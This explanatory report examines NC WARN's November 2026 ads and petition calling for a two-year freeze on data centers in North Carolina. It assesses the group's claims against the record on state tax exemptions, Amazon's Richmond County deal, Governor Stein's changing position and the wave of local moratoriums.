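# NC WARN's November 2026 Ads for a Freeze on Data Centers in North Carolina

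## What the ads say and who is involved

On November 10, 2026, the environmental group NC WARN announced statewide ads urging North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, to freeze the development of data centers for two years. Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. NC WARN says they cause pollution and raise power bills. It also objects to the gas-fired power plants that Duke Energy, the electric utility for much of the state, plans to build to supply data centers.

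The main ad is a 30-second video featuring Stein's 2025 remark that he was "damn excited" about Amazon's plan for a data center in Richmond County. Heilman (2026) announced the campaign in *Statewide Ads Press NC Governor to Freeze Data Center Development*, tracing the quote to a story in the Richmond Observer, a local news outlet, and writing that it was time for the governor to "make amends" by enacting the freeze. The campaign also has a web ad, a square image whose file name includes the words "Duke Data Center" and "latest lie." NC WARN had used "latest lie" in an October headline about Duke Energy's statement that a new settlement would protect other customers from data center costs. The file name suggests that the web ad targets the utility rather than the governor, who is the target of the video.

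The number of people who saw the ads is unknown. Heilman did not name any TV stations or websites, or give the ads' run length or cost. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no coverage of the ads and no reply from Stein or Duke Energy.

NC WARN has given more detail about its past ads. Its first ads aimed at Stein ran on TV newscasts, YouTube and other platforms, with an opening round of 12 weeks, according to *Statewide Ads Urge NC Governor Stein to Stop Duke Energy's Climate-Wrecking Practices* (2025). In March 2026, *Statewide Ads Criticize NC Governor for Promoting Duke Energy Deception* (2026) announced a video ad on news outlets, plus online and print versions. *Statewide Ad Campaign* (2023) announced TV, digital and print ads aimed at Stein's predecessor, Roy Cooper, one of which asked whether he was a "Climate Change Pretender." It also said that lawyers for media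 outlets had vetted the facts, a statement Heilman did not make about the 2026 ads. NC WARN (2018) ran a 15-second spot in all the state's major media markets accusing Duke Energy of abusing its monopoly. The group's underlying complaint has been much the same for eight years, that Duke Energy burns too much fossil fuel and state officials let it, but the demand for a data center freeze is new.

Supporters of data centers advertise too. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of Inside Climate News' *The Data Center Industry's PR Blitz Is Backfiring*, residents of Vance County, on the Virginia border, saw a TV commercial claiming that data centers pay their own energy costs so "North Carolina families don't have to." The digest describes the sponsor as a "front group" that did not disclose its backer. Inside Climate News also covered the Data Center Coalition, a Virginia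 industry association that has formed similar nonprofit groups in several states. The coalition reported $4.6 million in revenue in 2024, up from $304,000 in 2019.

### Data centers and the power they use

A data center holds racks of servers, which are computers that do work for users somewhere else. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so operators need cooling equipment, much of which uses water. People in the industry call the biggest sites hyperscale. According to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), these house thousands of servers and need massive amounts of energy and a steady supply of water.

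Carolina Public Press' *Data centers moratorium fever for NC local governments* counts at least 93 data centers operating in North Carolina, some more than a decade old, and more than 20 new projects announced since the start of 2025. It attributes the recent surge largely to AI. Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and answering each user's question then takes more computing. The chips use a lot of electricity, and companies want many of them in one place so that the chips can work on the same job.

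A data center's size is usually measured by the power it draws, in megawatts. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, a common benchmark for electricity bills, draws about 1.4 kilowatts on average over the month's roughly 730 hours. One megawatt running nonstop would supply about 730 such households, so a 100-megawatt data center at full power uses as much electricity as about 73,000 of them. The comparison is rough because a utility has to build for its busiest hour, when households draw well above their average but a data center draws about the same as always.

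State lawmakers have also used 100 megawatts as a threshold. According to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, the state House passed a bill in 2026 that would require sound assessments for proposed data centers of at least that size. The bill stalled in the Senate.

### The petition

The ads back up a petition that NC WARN launched in October. Rita Leadem, the group's assistant director, started it on the website Change.org, and Leadem (2026), in *Demand a Moratorium on Data Centers in North Carolina*, calls on Stein to do five things "immediately":

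1. Impose a two-year moratorium, or temporary halt, on the development and approval of "any and all new and proposed data centers."
2. Stop all state tax incentives and other subsidies for data centers.
3. Stop Duke Energy from recruiting data centers, which the petition says the company does to justify its expansion of fossil fuels.
4. Make sure that proposed and existing data centers disclose "all critical information" to the public, early enough for communities to make informed decisions.
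5. Set up a new, transparent and democratic way of making decisions, which puts the interests of the communities that developers target first.

The moratorium has no size threshold, and the petition does not define a data center. Read literally, it would stop a hospital or university from putting up a modest server building, as well as a technology company from building a site that uses as much power as a city. Moody (2026) reported in October, in *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*, that Piedmont Environmental Alliance, Yadkin Riverkeeper and two other groups want state lawmakers to pass a more limited measure, a two-year pause on hyperscale data centers only.

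It is also unclear whether the freeze would apply to projects already under way. The petition refers to "new and proposed" data centers, but in the November announcement Heilman asks Stein to freeze "current data center development," which, read literally, would include Amazon's project in Richmond County.

The petition's main reason for a pause is that data centers are spreading faster than anyone can study their effects on the climate, people and the environment. One sentence in the petition covers concerns about AI itself, such as its use in surveillance and war.

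The petition had 327 verified signatures on October 14 and 2,464 by November 5, five days before NC WARN announced the ads. For scale, North Carolina has about 11 million people. Change.org checks whether signers are real people, but the verified count doesn't show how many of them live in the state.

### NC WARN and Duke Energy

NC WARN is a 38-year-old nonprofit based in Durham. Its *About Us* page describes its work as "watch-dogging" Duke Energy and building public support for a quick change to renewable, affordable power and greater energy efficiency. Jim Warren has been executive director since 1993, according to the *Our Board* page. Individuals and families provide over 95% of the group's funding, according to its *Get Involved* page.

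NC WARN grew out of a late-1980s fight against a hazardous waste incinerator that the state wanted to build. By its own account, it has since helped defeat a long list of projects, many of them Duke Energy's. These include new reactors at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant, which Duke Energy canceled in 2013; a 21-megawatt gas plant on Duke University's campus, which the university put on hold; and the Atlantic Coast Pipeline, a 600-mile gas line that Duke Energy and its partner Dominion Energy dropped in 2020.

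It is hard to say how much of this NC WARN caused. Duke's cancellation of its planned Lee reactors in South Carolina, also on the list, came five months after the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, filed for bankruptcy. The same history includes a prediction that the Vogtle nuclear project in Georgia "will probably be canceled soon," but both of the new reactors there have been running since 2024. NC WARN's role in a 2021 regulatory win seems clearer. It and Friends of the Earth, another environmental group, petitioned the state's utility regulator over lobbying money, and the regulator responded by tightening the rules that keep utilities from charging customers for lobbying and public relations.

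Duke Energy, based in Charlotte, is a regulated monopoly. WHQR (2026) explains that customers in North Carolina can't choose their power company, so a state body must ensure that they get reliable service at reasonable rates while the company earns a reasonable profit. Those rates cover the company's costs plus a profit on its rate base, the value of the plants and equipment it owns. A utility can therefore earn more by building more, provided that regulators agree the new plants are needed. Much of NC WARN's distrust of Duke Energy's building plans comes from that incentive.

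NC WARN has challenged Duke Energy's monopoly before and lost. In 2015 it spent about $20,000 putting solar panels on the roof of a Greensboro church and began selling the church the electricity, Inside Climate News reported. It charged less than Duke did. The regulator ruled in 2016 that this made NC WARN a "public utility" infringing on Duke's territory, although the group was selling to a single nonprofit customer, according to North Carolina Judicial Branch's *State ex rel. Utils. Comm'n v. NC WARN*. NC WARN appealed, but the state Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2018 with a one-word opinion, according to Chapelboro's *North Carolina Court Upholds Group's Solar Power Violation*.

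### Who decides what in North Carolina

Stein, a Democrat, became governor in January 2025. NC WARN addresses all five of its demands to him, but other people hold most of the relevant powers.

Cities and counties decide how land may be used, mainly through zoning. The General Assembly, the state legislature, sets taxes, including the exemptions it offers to data centers that invest at least $75 million. Stein can propose tax changes, and WFDD's *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers* (2026) describes his office's plan to fully repeal the exemptions at the end of 2032. Republicans held the majority in both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so he needed their votes.

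The North Carolina Utilities Commission sets the rates that Duke Energy charges. It also decides whether a company may build a power plant, by granting or refusing a certificate of public convenience and necessity. In *State of NC Ex. Rel. Utils. Comm'n v. Friesian Holdings, LLC* (North Carolina Judicial Branch), the court upheld the Commission's refusal of a certificate for a solar plant, based partly on the cost to ratepayers, the customers whose bills pay for the electricity system. The Commission also approves the carbon plan, Duke Energy's long-term plan for building and closing plants. It does not regulate city-owned utilities.

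The Commission has five members who serve six-year terms. Under North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 62-10*, the governor appoints two, the legislature two and the state treasurer one. The governor had three seats until a December 2024 law gave one to the treasurer, as Carolina Journal's *Briner nominates van der Vaart to NC Utilities Commission* reported. NC WARN's 2023 ad campaign referred to "Cooper's Utilities Commission," which was fair in that the governor then had a majority of the seats, but it would not be fair to call the current commission Stein's.

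A separate agency, the Public Staff, represents customers. According to Public Staff's *About Us*, the legislature created it in 1977, and it takes part in every Commission case that affects rates or service and every application to build a power plant. It can investigate, testify and recommend, but the Commission decides. The two are easy to confuse because the Public Staff's full name includes the words "Utilities Commission," but North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Public Staff* says the Commission does not supervise, direct or control the agency. The difference matters because NC WARN's *Data Center Scandal Grows* (2026) cites a "state regulator's expert" as having called for a moratorium, and that expert worked for the Public Staff.

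### The claims behind the ads

The case for the freeze rests on five claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

NC WARN says that Stein helped bring the data centers in. Heilman's announcement says Stein helped "fuel the data center frenzy" and refers to his office's "assistance to Duke Energy" in recruiting. The video quotes only Stein's public praise of Amazon, which is different from helping Duke Energy find customers. NC WARN was still looking for documents about that assistance in October, when Heilman (2026), in *NC WARN Files Public Right-to-Know Demand Over AI Data Centers*, announced a public records request to the governor's office and the Commerce Department.

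The ads also say that data centers pollute the air and water and make noise. NC WARN's campaign page links this pollution to asthma, cancer and lost sleep, and says that many data centers need several million gallons of drinking water a day, as much as a town of 50,000. These effects depend heavily on how a site cools its servers, how often it runs backup generators and how close the neighbors are.

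Stein and NC WARN partly agree on power bills. In August 2026, the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy* cited a recommendation from the governor's energy task force for measures to protect residential customers from the effects of data centers. In late October, NC WARN published a release titled "Gov. Stein is Right about Data Centers Driving up NC Power Bills 70%." Yet on its campaign page, NC WARN says Duke Energy's building plans could triple bills "in the coming years," which would be a 200% increase. The two figures must be based on different periods or assumptions.

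NC WARN also holds that data centers are driving a huge expansion of fossil fuels. In its October records announcement, it called data centers the "sole justification" for Duke Energy's plans, but on its campaign page it calls them the "main justification," which is much easier to defend. The page's $63 billion price for the expansion includes nuclear plants as well as fossil fuels and covers both Carolinas.

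Finally, the ads claim that Stein can stop all this. NC WARN's wording has become stronger over the year. In June it urged him to "publicly demand" a statewide moratorium, and a letter that NC WARN (2026) sent him that month asked him to implement one. By November it was asking him to "enact" it. Neither the announcement nor the petition cites a law that would let him do so. When NC WARN launched the petition, it asked him to use his "authority and political power." The difference matters, because using authority would mean signing an order himself, as New York's governor did in July 2026 for hyperscale data centers, while using political power would mean pressing the people who have the authority. Lawmakers already had a bill to work from, House Bill 1189, which proposed a two-year statewide moratorium on data center permits.

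## How the state recruited data centers and how the governor's position changed

North Carolina had been giving data centers tax breaks for 18 years when Stein took office. According to WFAE's *Data centers in NC don't pay taxes on their supplies* (2026), the legislature created the first in its 2006 budget, exempting data centers that invested at least $250 million from sales tax on their electricity and business property. Lawmakers adjusted the exemption in 2010, partly to draw data centers to counties that had struggled to attract employers. In 2015 they cut the threshold to $75 million, opened the exemption to buildings with several tenants, and clarified that it covered cooling equipment and computer hardware. Jason Saine, the Republican representative who championed the 2015 changes, told WFAE that the state had to compete with places like Virginia, which were "pulling ahead." Saine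 has since become a lobbyist, though he does not currently represent data center interests.

### Who qualifies and what they save

The tax is the sales and use tax, which buyers pay on most goods they buy in North Carolina or bring in from elsewhere. To avoid it, a data center has to meet three conditions, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026). Its owners, users and tenants must together invest at least $75 million of private money within five years. It must pay at least half the cost of health insurance for its full-time employees. It must also meet a wage standard, except in the poorest tier of counties. The official formula usually sets that standard at 110% of 90% of the county's average wage, or 99%, although WFAE (2026) described it as paying more than the average.

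North Carolina doesn't require data centers to create a minimum number of jobs to qualify for its sales and use tax exemptions. Virginia requires 50 new jobs and Illinois 20, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026). A company describes its planned investment to Commerce, which issues a written determination that the project qualifies. The company has to prove that it made the investment only if the Department of Revenue audits it. Commerce issued 37 of these determinations between 2015 and 2025.

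At the typical combined tax rate of about 7%, a company that bought $100 million worth of servers without the exemption would owe $4.75 million to the state and about $2.25 million to local governments. With the exemption, it would owe nothing. Commerce puts the cost of eligible equipment at $3.5 million to $5.3 million per megawatt, so equipping a 100-megawatt data center would cost $350 million to $530 million, and the exemption would save the buyer about $25 million to $37 million. The buyer would save again each time it replaced its servers.

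### Amazon in Richmond County

Amazon announced plans on June 4, 2025 to spend $10 billion on a data center campus in Richmond County. Many textile and apparel jobs in the region had disappeared a generation earlier, according to AP's *Amazon planning $10B investment in North Carolina for data center* (2025). Amazon and the state both promised at least 500 jobs. In the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Governor Stein Announces Amazon Plans to Invest $10 Billion in North Carolina* (2025), Stein called the investment one of the largest in state history and looked forward to more, "as we continue to attract top technology companies like Amazon."

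Stein's "damn excited" remark in NC WARN's video was about one company's investment in one rural county, but the ad uses it to show general enthusiasm for data centers. His written statement about continuing to attract companies like Amazon would have supported NC WARN's argument better.

Few people in Richmond County knew that Amazon planned to build a data center there before the company announced it. Inside Climate News' *Inside the Secretive Deal for a $10 Billion Data Center* reconstructs the deal from public records and the minutes of county meetings. On March 19, 2025, county officials drafted a confidential agreement to sell a 646-acre forest and a disused chicken farm to a buyer code-named Project Blue Marlin. Two weeks later, the commissioners rezoned the farm for heavy industry, and in May they voted to sell the land for $26 million. They held the legally required public hearings,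 but nobody from the public spoke, and no public document disclosed that the land was for a data center. Some of the commissioners seem not to have known who the buyer was. The night before Amazon's announcement, after they approved the tax breaks, the county manager told them that they would "finally figure out who those guys are" the next day.

Richmond County will pay Amazon cash grants for 20 years equal to 50% of the property tax on its data center buildings and 65% of the tax on the equipment inside them, according to Carolina Journal's *Amazon plans $10B AI data center in Richmond County*. In return, Amazon must invest $1 billion and create 50 jobs by the end of 2030, a tenth of the $10 billion and 500 jobs it announced. Inside Climate News found that contractors count toward the 50. Amazon promised the 500 jobs only once the site is fully built. It may well create them all, but it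 can collect the grants without doing so. Critics on the right included Brian Balfour of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in Raleigh, who called the agreement a "crony deal" and pointed out that local businesses get no such break.

News reports differ on whether the state gave Amazon anything. Carolina Journal wrote that there were reportedly no state incentives, and Axios' *Amazon to invest $10 billion into AI data centers in North Carolina* (2025) reported that the state had approved none so far. But Inside Climate News wrote that Amazon would get the state sales tax exemption on certain equipment. These accounts are compatible because the state doesn't negotiate the exemption with each company, and any data center that meets the conditions can claim it. If Amazon spent half of its $10 billion on exempt equipment, it would save $350 million at a 7% tax rate, or $700,000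 for each promised job. The half is only a guess for illustration, since the law allows the real figure to stay secret.

Secrecy has also become a grievance. Richmond County leaders told WSOC-TV that they had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon before the announcement (*Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies*, 2026). In October 2026, Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud computing business, said the company no longer uses such agreements with government agencies. Amazon also announced a $1 billion community investment program tied to data center construction. Its original community fund for Richmond County was $150,000.

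State officials challenged Amazon's secrecy at least once. When the company tried to keep its air pollution permit application confidential, the state's Division of Air Quality told it to justify the request or refile with all emissions data disclosed, Inside Climate News reported. Amazon refiled two weeks later without asking for confidentiality. It said it had only been trying to protect proprietary details about its equipment and operations.

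### Stein turns against the tax breaks

In September 2025 Stein's office was still presenting the Amazon campus as a success. In *Governor Stein Announces Executive Order on AI* (2025), the office listed the campus among the state's large AI projects but warned that AI would place significant new demands on the electricity grid. By January 2026 Stein was saying that data centers should "pay their fair share" for power, according to WFAE's *Gov. Stein joins federal officials to pressure data centers* (2026).

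Stein turned to data centers' taxes that spring. In an interim report on February 15, 2026, the Energy Policy Task Force, a bipartisan advisory group he had set up in 2025, recommended that state agencies work out the "dollar and strategic value" of the sales tax exemptions. Nobody knew what the exemptions cost, because the law didn't require companies to report what they saved. The only official figure was a 2015 projection of $4 million a year by legislative staff.

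The Department of Commerce sent the task force a new estimate on April 6. Its analysts had no tax returns to work from, so they started with the size of the industry, which had about 800 megawatts of data centers operating at the end of 2025 and another 6,300 megawatts planned or under construction. To estimate the electricity savings, they calculated a typical bill at Duke Energy's rates for customers with steady demand. A 50-megawatt data center running at an average of 75% of its capacity would pay about $20 million a year for power, so the exemption would save it $1.4 million. For equipment, they combined industry figures on cost per megawatt with an assumption that data centers replace about 13% of their equipment each year.

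| Exempt purchase | Existing data centers | Planned projects, if all are built | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $20 million a year | $160 million a year | Taxable |
| Replacement equipment | $25–37 million a year | $205–308 million a year | Exempt |
| Equipment for new data centers | Not estimated | $1.5–2.3 billion in total | Exempt |

In a memo of the same date and title, the North Carolina Governor's Office rounded the annual totals to $50 million now and $450 million if all the planned projects go ahead. That is a fair summary, since the annual figures for existing and planned data centers add up to between $410 million and $525 million.

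The $50 million figure is probably somewhat high, since Commerce assumed that every existing data center qualifies. The $450 million figure is much less certain. It would be reached only if developers build about eight times the state's current capacity, and the 6,300 megawatts include early-stage projects that may never get land, power or zoning approval. Still, even the low end of the estimate for existing data centers is 11 times what legislative staff projected in 2015.

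Stein's office gave the task force three options: repeal the exemptions, attach conditions to them, or leave them alone. It acknowledged that repeal could discourage investment, and that data centers may be among the few big investments available to some areas that can't support large numbers of new jobs. But it also cited a report commissioned by Georgia's state auditors, which found that 70% of the data centers in that state would have been built without a tax exemption. It added that almost all data center companies say their top concern is how fast they can get power.

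Stein questioned the exemptions on April 8, when the task force met. "We lived in an entirely different world at that time," he said of the years when lawmakers passed them (Zhu, 2026). In a social media post that day, he asked whether the state really wanted to subsidize data centers' energy use "when they are making everyone else's power bills go up" (White, *Stein questions whether state's data center incentives still make sense*).

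Some Republicans also had doubts about the exemptions. Phil Berger, the Senate leader, told reporters in April that data centers were "a good thing" but that he wasn't sure they still needed that kind of incentive to come. The main sponsors of House Bill 1213, which dealt with the exemptions, included two Republicans and a Democrat. In May, Berger and House Speaker Destin Hall agreed on a budget framework that would end the exemption for electricity, according to WFAE's *NC budget framework would roll back data centers' tax exemption* (2026).

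Stein's June proposal to end the exemptions by 2032 went further because it also covered construction and equipment. The Data Center Coalition replied that this "sends a signal that North Carolina is closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*). "Closed" is a big exaggeration. Stein's plan would have given companies about six years' notice, and if North Carolina is anything like Georgia, most data centers would come anyway. The coalition is right that money matters to its members, and most states offer some kind of exemption. Dan Diorio, another of the coalition's officials, told WFAE in April that the exemption was "a key factor," but he also listed abundant electricity, land and workers.

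The legislature adopted only part of what Stein wanted. On July 7 he signed a budget that ended the electricity exemption, starting with the first billing period beginning on or after August 6, much sooner than he had proposed. But lawmakers kept the equipment exemption, with no end date. By Commerce's figures, they ended a tax break worth $20 million a year and kept one worth $25 million to $37 million. The gap is wider for future projects because the equipment that developers buy during construction, which accounts for the $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion in the estimate, is still exempt.

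A companion law requires data centers to file quarterly reports on the tax they pay on electricity, with the first due on October 30, 2026. The reports will give the state a much better idea of how much data centers spend on power, but they won't show the cost of the equipment exemption, which is now the more important figure.

Full repeal would have been unusual. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center subsidies. It found that only eight states passed one, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies.

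Stein's administration hasn't turned against the industry as a whole. In August his commerce secretary, Lee Lilley, told an audience in Winston-Salem that the state needed to capitalize on the AI boom (Laissle, 2026, *NC commerce secretary says state needs to capitalize on AI boom*). By then, Stein seems to have welcomed data centers but thought they should cover their own costs.

### Jobs and local revenue

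NC WARN's case against the subsidies relies on a 2026 report by the NC Budget & Tax Center, a research group that has long criticized corporate tax breaks. According to Heilman's October summary, the center estimates that the state is on course to give data centers billions of dollars in incentives, tax credits and other subsidies. The center also says that data centers provide very few permanent jobs, that those jobs pay poorly, and that tech companies exaggerate job numbers by counting temporary construction work. Heilman didn't explain how the center reached its estimate, but "billions" is consistent with Commerce's figures if developers build most of the planned projects.

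The claim about exaggeration doesn't fit the Amazon project very well. Heilman says "tech corporations [and state leaders]" inflate the numbers, and the brackets suggest that NC WARN added the state leaders. Amazon's 500 jobs are permanent positions such as engineers and network specialists. The company counted the thousands of construction jobs separately, Carolina Journal reported. The claim about low pay is also doubtful as a general rule, because data centers in most counties have to meet a wage standard to get the exemption.

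The center's claim that data centers create few permanent jobs is better supported. Amazon's plan works out to $20 million of investment per job. Stein's office told the task force that a data center usually brings far fewer jobs than a factory that uses a similar amount of electricity or costs a similar amount to build. The office said this is why recent data center projects have either not applied for the state's discretionary incentives or not received them.

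Independent research is consistent with this, especially for places like Richmond County. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) describes a study that found a 4% rise in jobs in cities and hardly any effect on rural economies. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that data centers create local jobs, but fewer than the industry had claimed, and have no effect on wages, according to Fortune (2026). Brookings also found that subsidies may matter most for the data centers that create the fewest jobs. If so, tax breaks tend to attract the projects that do the least for local employment.

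The industry has a better argument on local tax revenue. NAIOP Charlotte (2026), a trade group for commercial real estate developers, says a data center's tax assessment is ten times that of an online retailer's warehouse on the same land. Richmond County will hand back 50% of Amazon's tax on buildings and 65% of its tax on equipment, so it keeps between 35% and 50% of the total. If the tenfold figure holds there, the county would still collect 3.5 to 5 times as much as it would from a warehouse that paid in full. A data center also adds few households, so the county has few additional children to educate. But the tenfold figure comes from an interested party, and the comparison leaves out the local share of the sales tax that data centers don't pay on equipment.

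NAIOP Charlotte also credits 48 projects that went through Duke Energy in 2025 with $24 billion of investment in the state. If that total includes Amazon's plan, the plan would account for more than 40% of it. Data center investment doesn't translate directly into local income, because much of it pays for chips and servers made elsewhere.

### The records request

On October 1, 2026, NC WARN requested all state records about the employees who worked on recruiting data centers and the resources they spent on it. Heilman wrote that the group also wanted to know how much time those employees had spent "strategizing" with developers and Duke Energy. NC WARN asked the state because, as Heilman acknowledged, the group has no straightforward way to make Duke Energy disclose what it spends on recruiting.

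Heilman's statement that agencies must turn over all pertinent records "or face legal action" is broadly right but omits an exception for economic development. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reported that Person County used the exception in December 2025 to withhold documents about a Microsoft site, including nondisclosure agreements, arguing that Microsoft had not committed to a specific project there. An attorney with the North Carolina Press Association disagreed because the county had already announced the land deal. The state could likewise try to withhold records about companies that are still choosing a site, but it would have a much harder time doing so for Amazon, which publicly committed to Richmond County in June 2025.

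Heilman's November announcement mentioned the request but no reply, and none of the later releases on NC WARN's *Top News* page reports one. The law requires officials to provide copies as promptly as possible but sets no fixed deadline for most requests. A request for "all records" on a subject can take months to fill, so the lack of a reported reply doesn't show that the state is stonewalling.

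### Did Stein help recruit data centers?

The governor promoted data centers. He celebrated Amazon's arrival and spoke of attracting more companies like it, and three months later his office cited the project as an achievement. The Economic Development Partnership of North Carolina, the nonprofit that recruits businesses for the state, also explains the tax breaks to companies in *Data Centers Sales & Use Tax Exemptions*.

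It is much less clear that Stein brought in any data center that would not have come otherwise. The exemptions long predated his term, and Commerce certifies projects under criteria the legislature wrote. Richmond County negotiated the local tax breaks. Duke Energy had worked with the county for years to prepare the Amazon site, which went through a site readiness program in 2019, according to Axios. Stein had been in office only 11 weeks when county officials drafted the confidential land agreement. State officials very likely spoke to Amazon before the announcement, since the governor's office published its own press release the same day, but what they offered or did is not public.

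No public evidence yet supports the more specific charge that Stein's office helped Duke Energy recruit data centers. Of the records NC WARN has requested, emails and meeting notes from early 2025 would be the most useful, because they could show whether the state sought out Amazon or only celebrated the company's decision.

In its November announcement, NC WARN also gave Stein no credit for trying to end data centers' tax breaks. Heilman wrote only that the governor had "retreated on publicly praising" data centers. In a June letter, the group had thanked him for calling for an end to the tax exemption on data centers' electricity. Its petition calls for an end to all state tax incentives for data centers, and Stein proposed something close to this in June, though on a slower schedule.

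## Why towns and counties paused data centers

By the time NC WARN announced its ads, at least 57 local governments in North Carolina had adopted data center moratoriums. The count was compiled by the Charlotte TV station WJZY and reported on November 3 in WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). It includes Mooresville, a town north of Charlotte that had voted the night before, and 56 other "municipalities." That word probably includes counties, since counties adopted many of the earlier moratoriums.

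North Carolina towns and counties passed nearly all of their data center moratoriums within nine months. Gates County, in the rural northeast, passed a one-year moratorium in June 2025, the earliest on a list that the City of Charlotte (2026) compiled for a committee meeting on June 1, 2026. Kings Mountain, Canton and Chatham County followed in February 2026, and the list had 12 places by the end of May. It was probably incomplete, because Carolina Public Press (2026) reported "dozens" of moratoriums about a week later. In late August, Carolina Journal reported more than 30 since February but did not say who had counted them.

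Based on those figures, the total appears to have nearly doubled between late August and early November, but WJZY and Carolina Journal may have counted differently. WJZY counted governments that have adopted a moratorium, so its figure may include some whose moratoriums have expired. Mount Airy's, for example, was for only 60 days when the city approved it in July, according to WFDD's *Mount Airy joins growing list of communities pausing data center development* (2026). At the other extreme, Cary adopted an 18-month pause, as Holiday and Chen (2026) reported in September in *On the heels of Cary's adopted data center moratorium, Raleigh City Council*. NC WARN's two-year freeze would be even longer.

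Many of these places had no rules for data centers. None of the 12 governments on Charlotte's list had defined the term in its ordinances before its moratorium. Some had no data center proposals either. Hillsborough's mayor, Mark Bell, told Carolina Public Press that the town had received no requests and that nobody spoke at its public hearing. He said the town's water and sewer systems "could not support a hyperscale data center." Boiling Spring Lakes, on the coast, also had no proposals when it passed a year-long moratorium in June. Its town manager said the pause would let the town decide "if and how we want them."

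Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation told Carolina Journal that local moratoriums probably won't have much practical effect, because few places have the power, transmission lines, water and land that a large data center needs. Hillsborough illustrates his point. The count of 57 is a better guide to how worried local officials are than to how many projects they have stopped.

Local governments can also write rules without a moratorium. Salisbury amended its land development ordinance on June 2 to allow data centers within limits on size, noise and water use. But a developer had asked for the amendment, and residents of surrounding Rowan County were already organizing against data centers there.

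### What state law allows

General Statute 160D-107, *Moratoria* (North Carolina General Assembly), lets local governments temporarily suspend "any development approval required by law," but not for the purpose of writing new housing rules. They normally have to hold a public hearing first. According to *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a guide from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, a pause of 60 days or less requires one newspaper notice a week ahead, while a longer pause requires two published notices. The lighter requirement may be why Durham and Mount Airy chose 60 days.

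Durham's municipal code also lets officials stop accepting and reviewing applications once they call a hearing. This keeps developers from rushing to file before the vote.

The ordinance itself must contain four statements:

1. What problem makes the moratorium necessary, which alternatives the government considered, and why they were inadequate.
2. Which approvals it suspends, and how suspending them will help with the problem.
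3. When it ends, and why it needs to last that long.
4. What the government will do in the meantime, and on what schedule.

The statute sets no maximum length, but a moratorium can't last longer than the local government needs to deal with the problem it named. It can extend the moratorium only if it has taken all the "reasonable and feasible" steps it promised and can point to new facts that justify more time. A town therefore can't ban data centers by renewing a pause forever.

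Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium doesn't apply to a project that already has a valid building permit, a complete application for a special use permit, or an approved site-specific plan that gives the developer a legal right to build. It also doesn't apply if the developer has already spent substantial money in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval. Developers with other complete applications may have to wait, but when processing resumes they can choose to have the old rules apply.

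Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and the courts must give the case priority. The local government has to show that it followed the required procedure. Eco Tip West, a data center developer, sued Chatham County on April 23, 2026, arguing that the county's one-year moratorium violates state and constitutional law and that the company's project is exempt from it.

### Charlotte's pause

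Charlotte's city council voted unanimously on June 8 for a 150-day moratorium. Until then, developers could build data centers in eight of the city's zoning districts "by right," meaning without a council vote, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). Some of those districts were next to homes. City staff told the council in June how a moratorium would affect the four projects they knew about:

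| Project | Data center floor area | Expected power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse | 1.25 million sq ft | 300–500 megawatts | Exempt: council approved its zoning plan in 2023 |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | 2.34 million sq ft | 400 megawatts | Exempt: council approved its zoning plan in 2025 |
| Digital Uptown | 165,000 sq ft | 12 megawatts | Exempt: already in permitting |
| American Tower | Up to 40,000 sq ft | 3 megawatts | Paused |

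The exempt projects total 712 to 912 megawatts, so the moratorium paused less than half of 1% of the planned capacity. That percentage doesn't fully measure the moratorium's effect, because nobody knows how many developers would have applied since June without it. Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026) reported that the developer of PowerHouse expects to finish the first of its five buildings in April 2027.

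Activists had also campaigned door to door against American Tower's project. Carolina Public Press reported that the moratorium would not stop it, but the city's list shows the company's rezoning request as paused. The report and the list may refer to different stages of the work.

City staff also proposed exempting computer facilities that mainly serve a business, hospital or government agency's own operations.

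The city planned to spend the first 75 days on research and the rest on drafting new rules. In August, City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026) set out how much it could legally do:

| Concern | Already in place | Could add | Outside the city's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | County air permit | Air quality assessment with each application | Changing air standards without state or federal approval |
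| Water | Impact studies for large users; upgrades at developers' expense | Water conservation plan | Requiring a particular cooling system |
| Noise | Violations for exceeding sound limits | Noise mitigation plan; stricter noise ordinance | Eliminating noise completely |
| Location | Setbacks, height limits and screening | Meetings or notices for neighbors | Removing data centers from districts that now allow them |

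The most important limit is that Charlotte can't simply rezone land to keep data centers away from houses, because a 2024 state law bars local governments from reducing what owners may build on their land without the owners' consent. The city can still make developers submit more plans and studies. Staff were still looking into whether it could create a separate category with tougher requirements for the biggest sites.

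Charlotte's 150-day moratorium ran out before the city had new rules. On October 26, the council voted unanimously to extend it to October 18, 2027 at the latest, which would bring the total to about 16 months. Council member Kimberly Owens said the city had no other option (Turner, 2026, *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months*). During the extension, the city plans to hire a consultant to draft policy language and detailed requirements for reducing data centers' effects (City of Charlotte, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions*). A task force of residents and specialists will also finish its recommendations.

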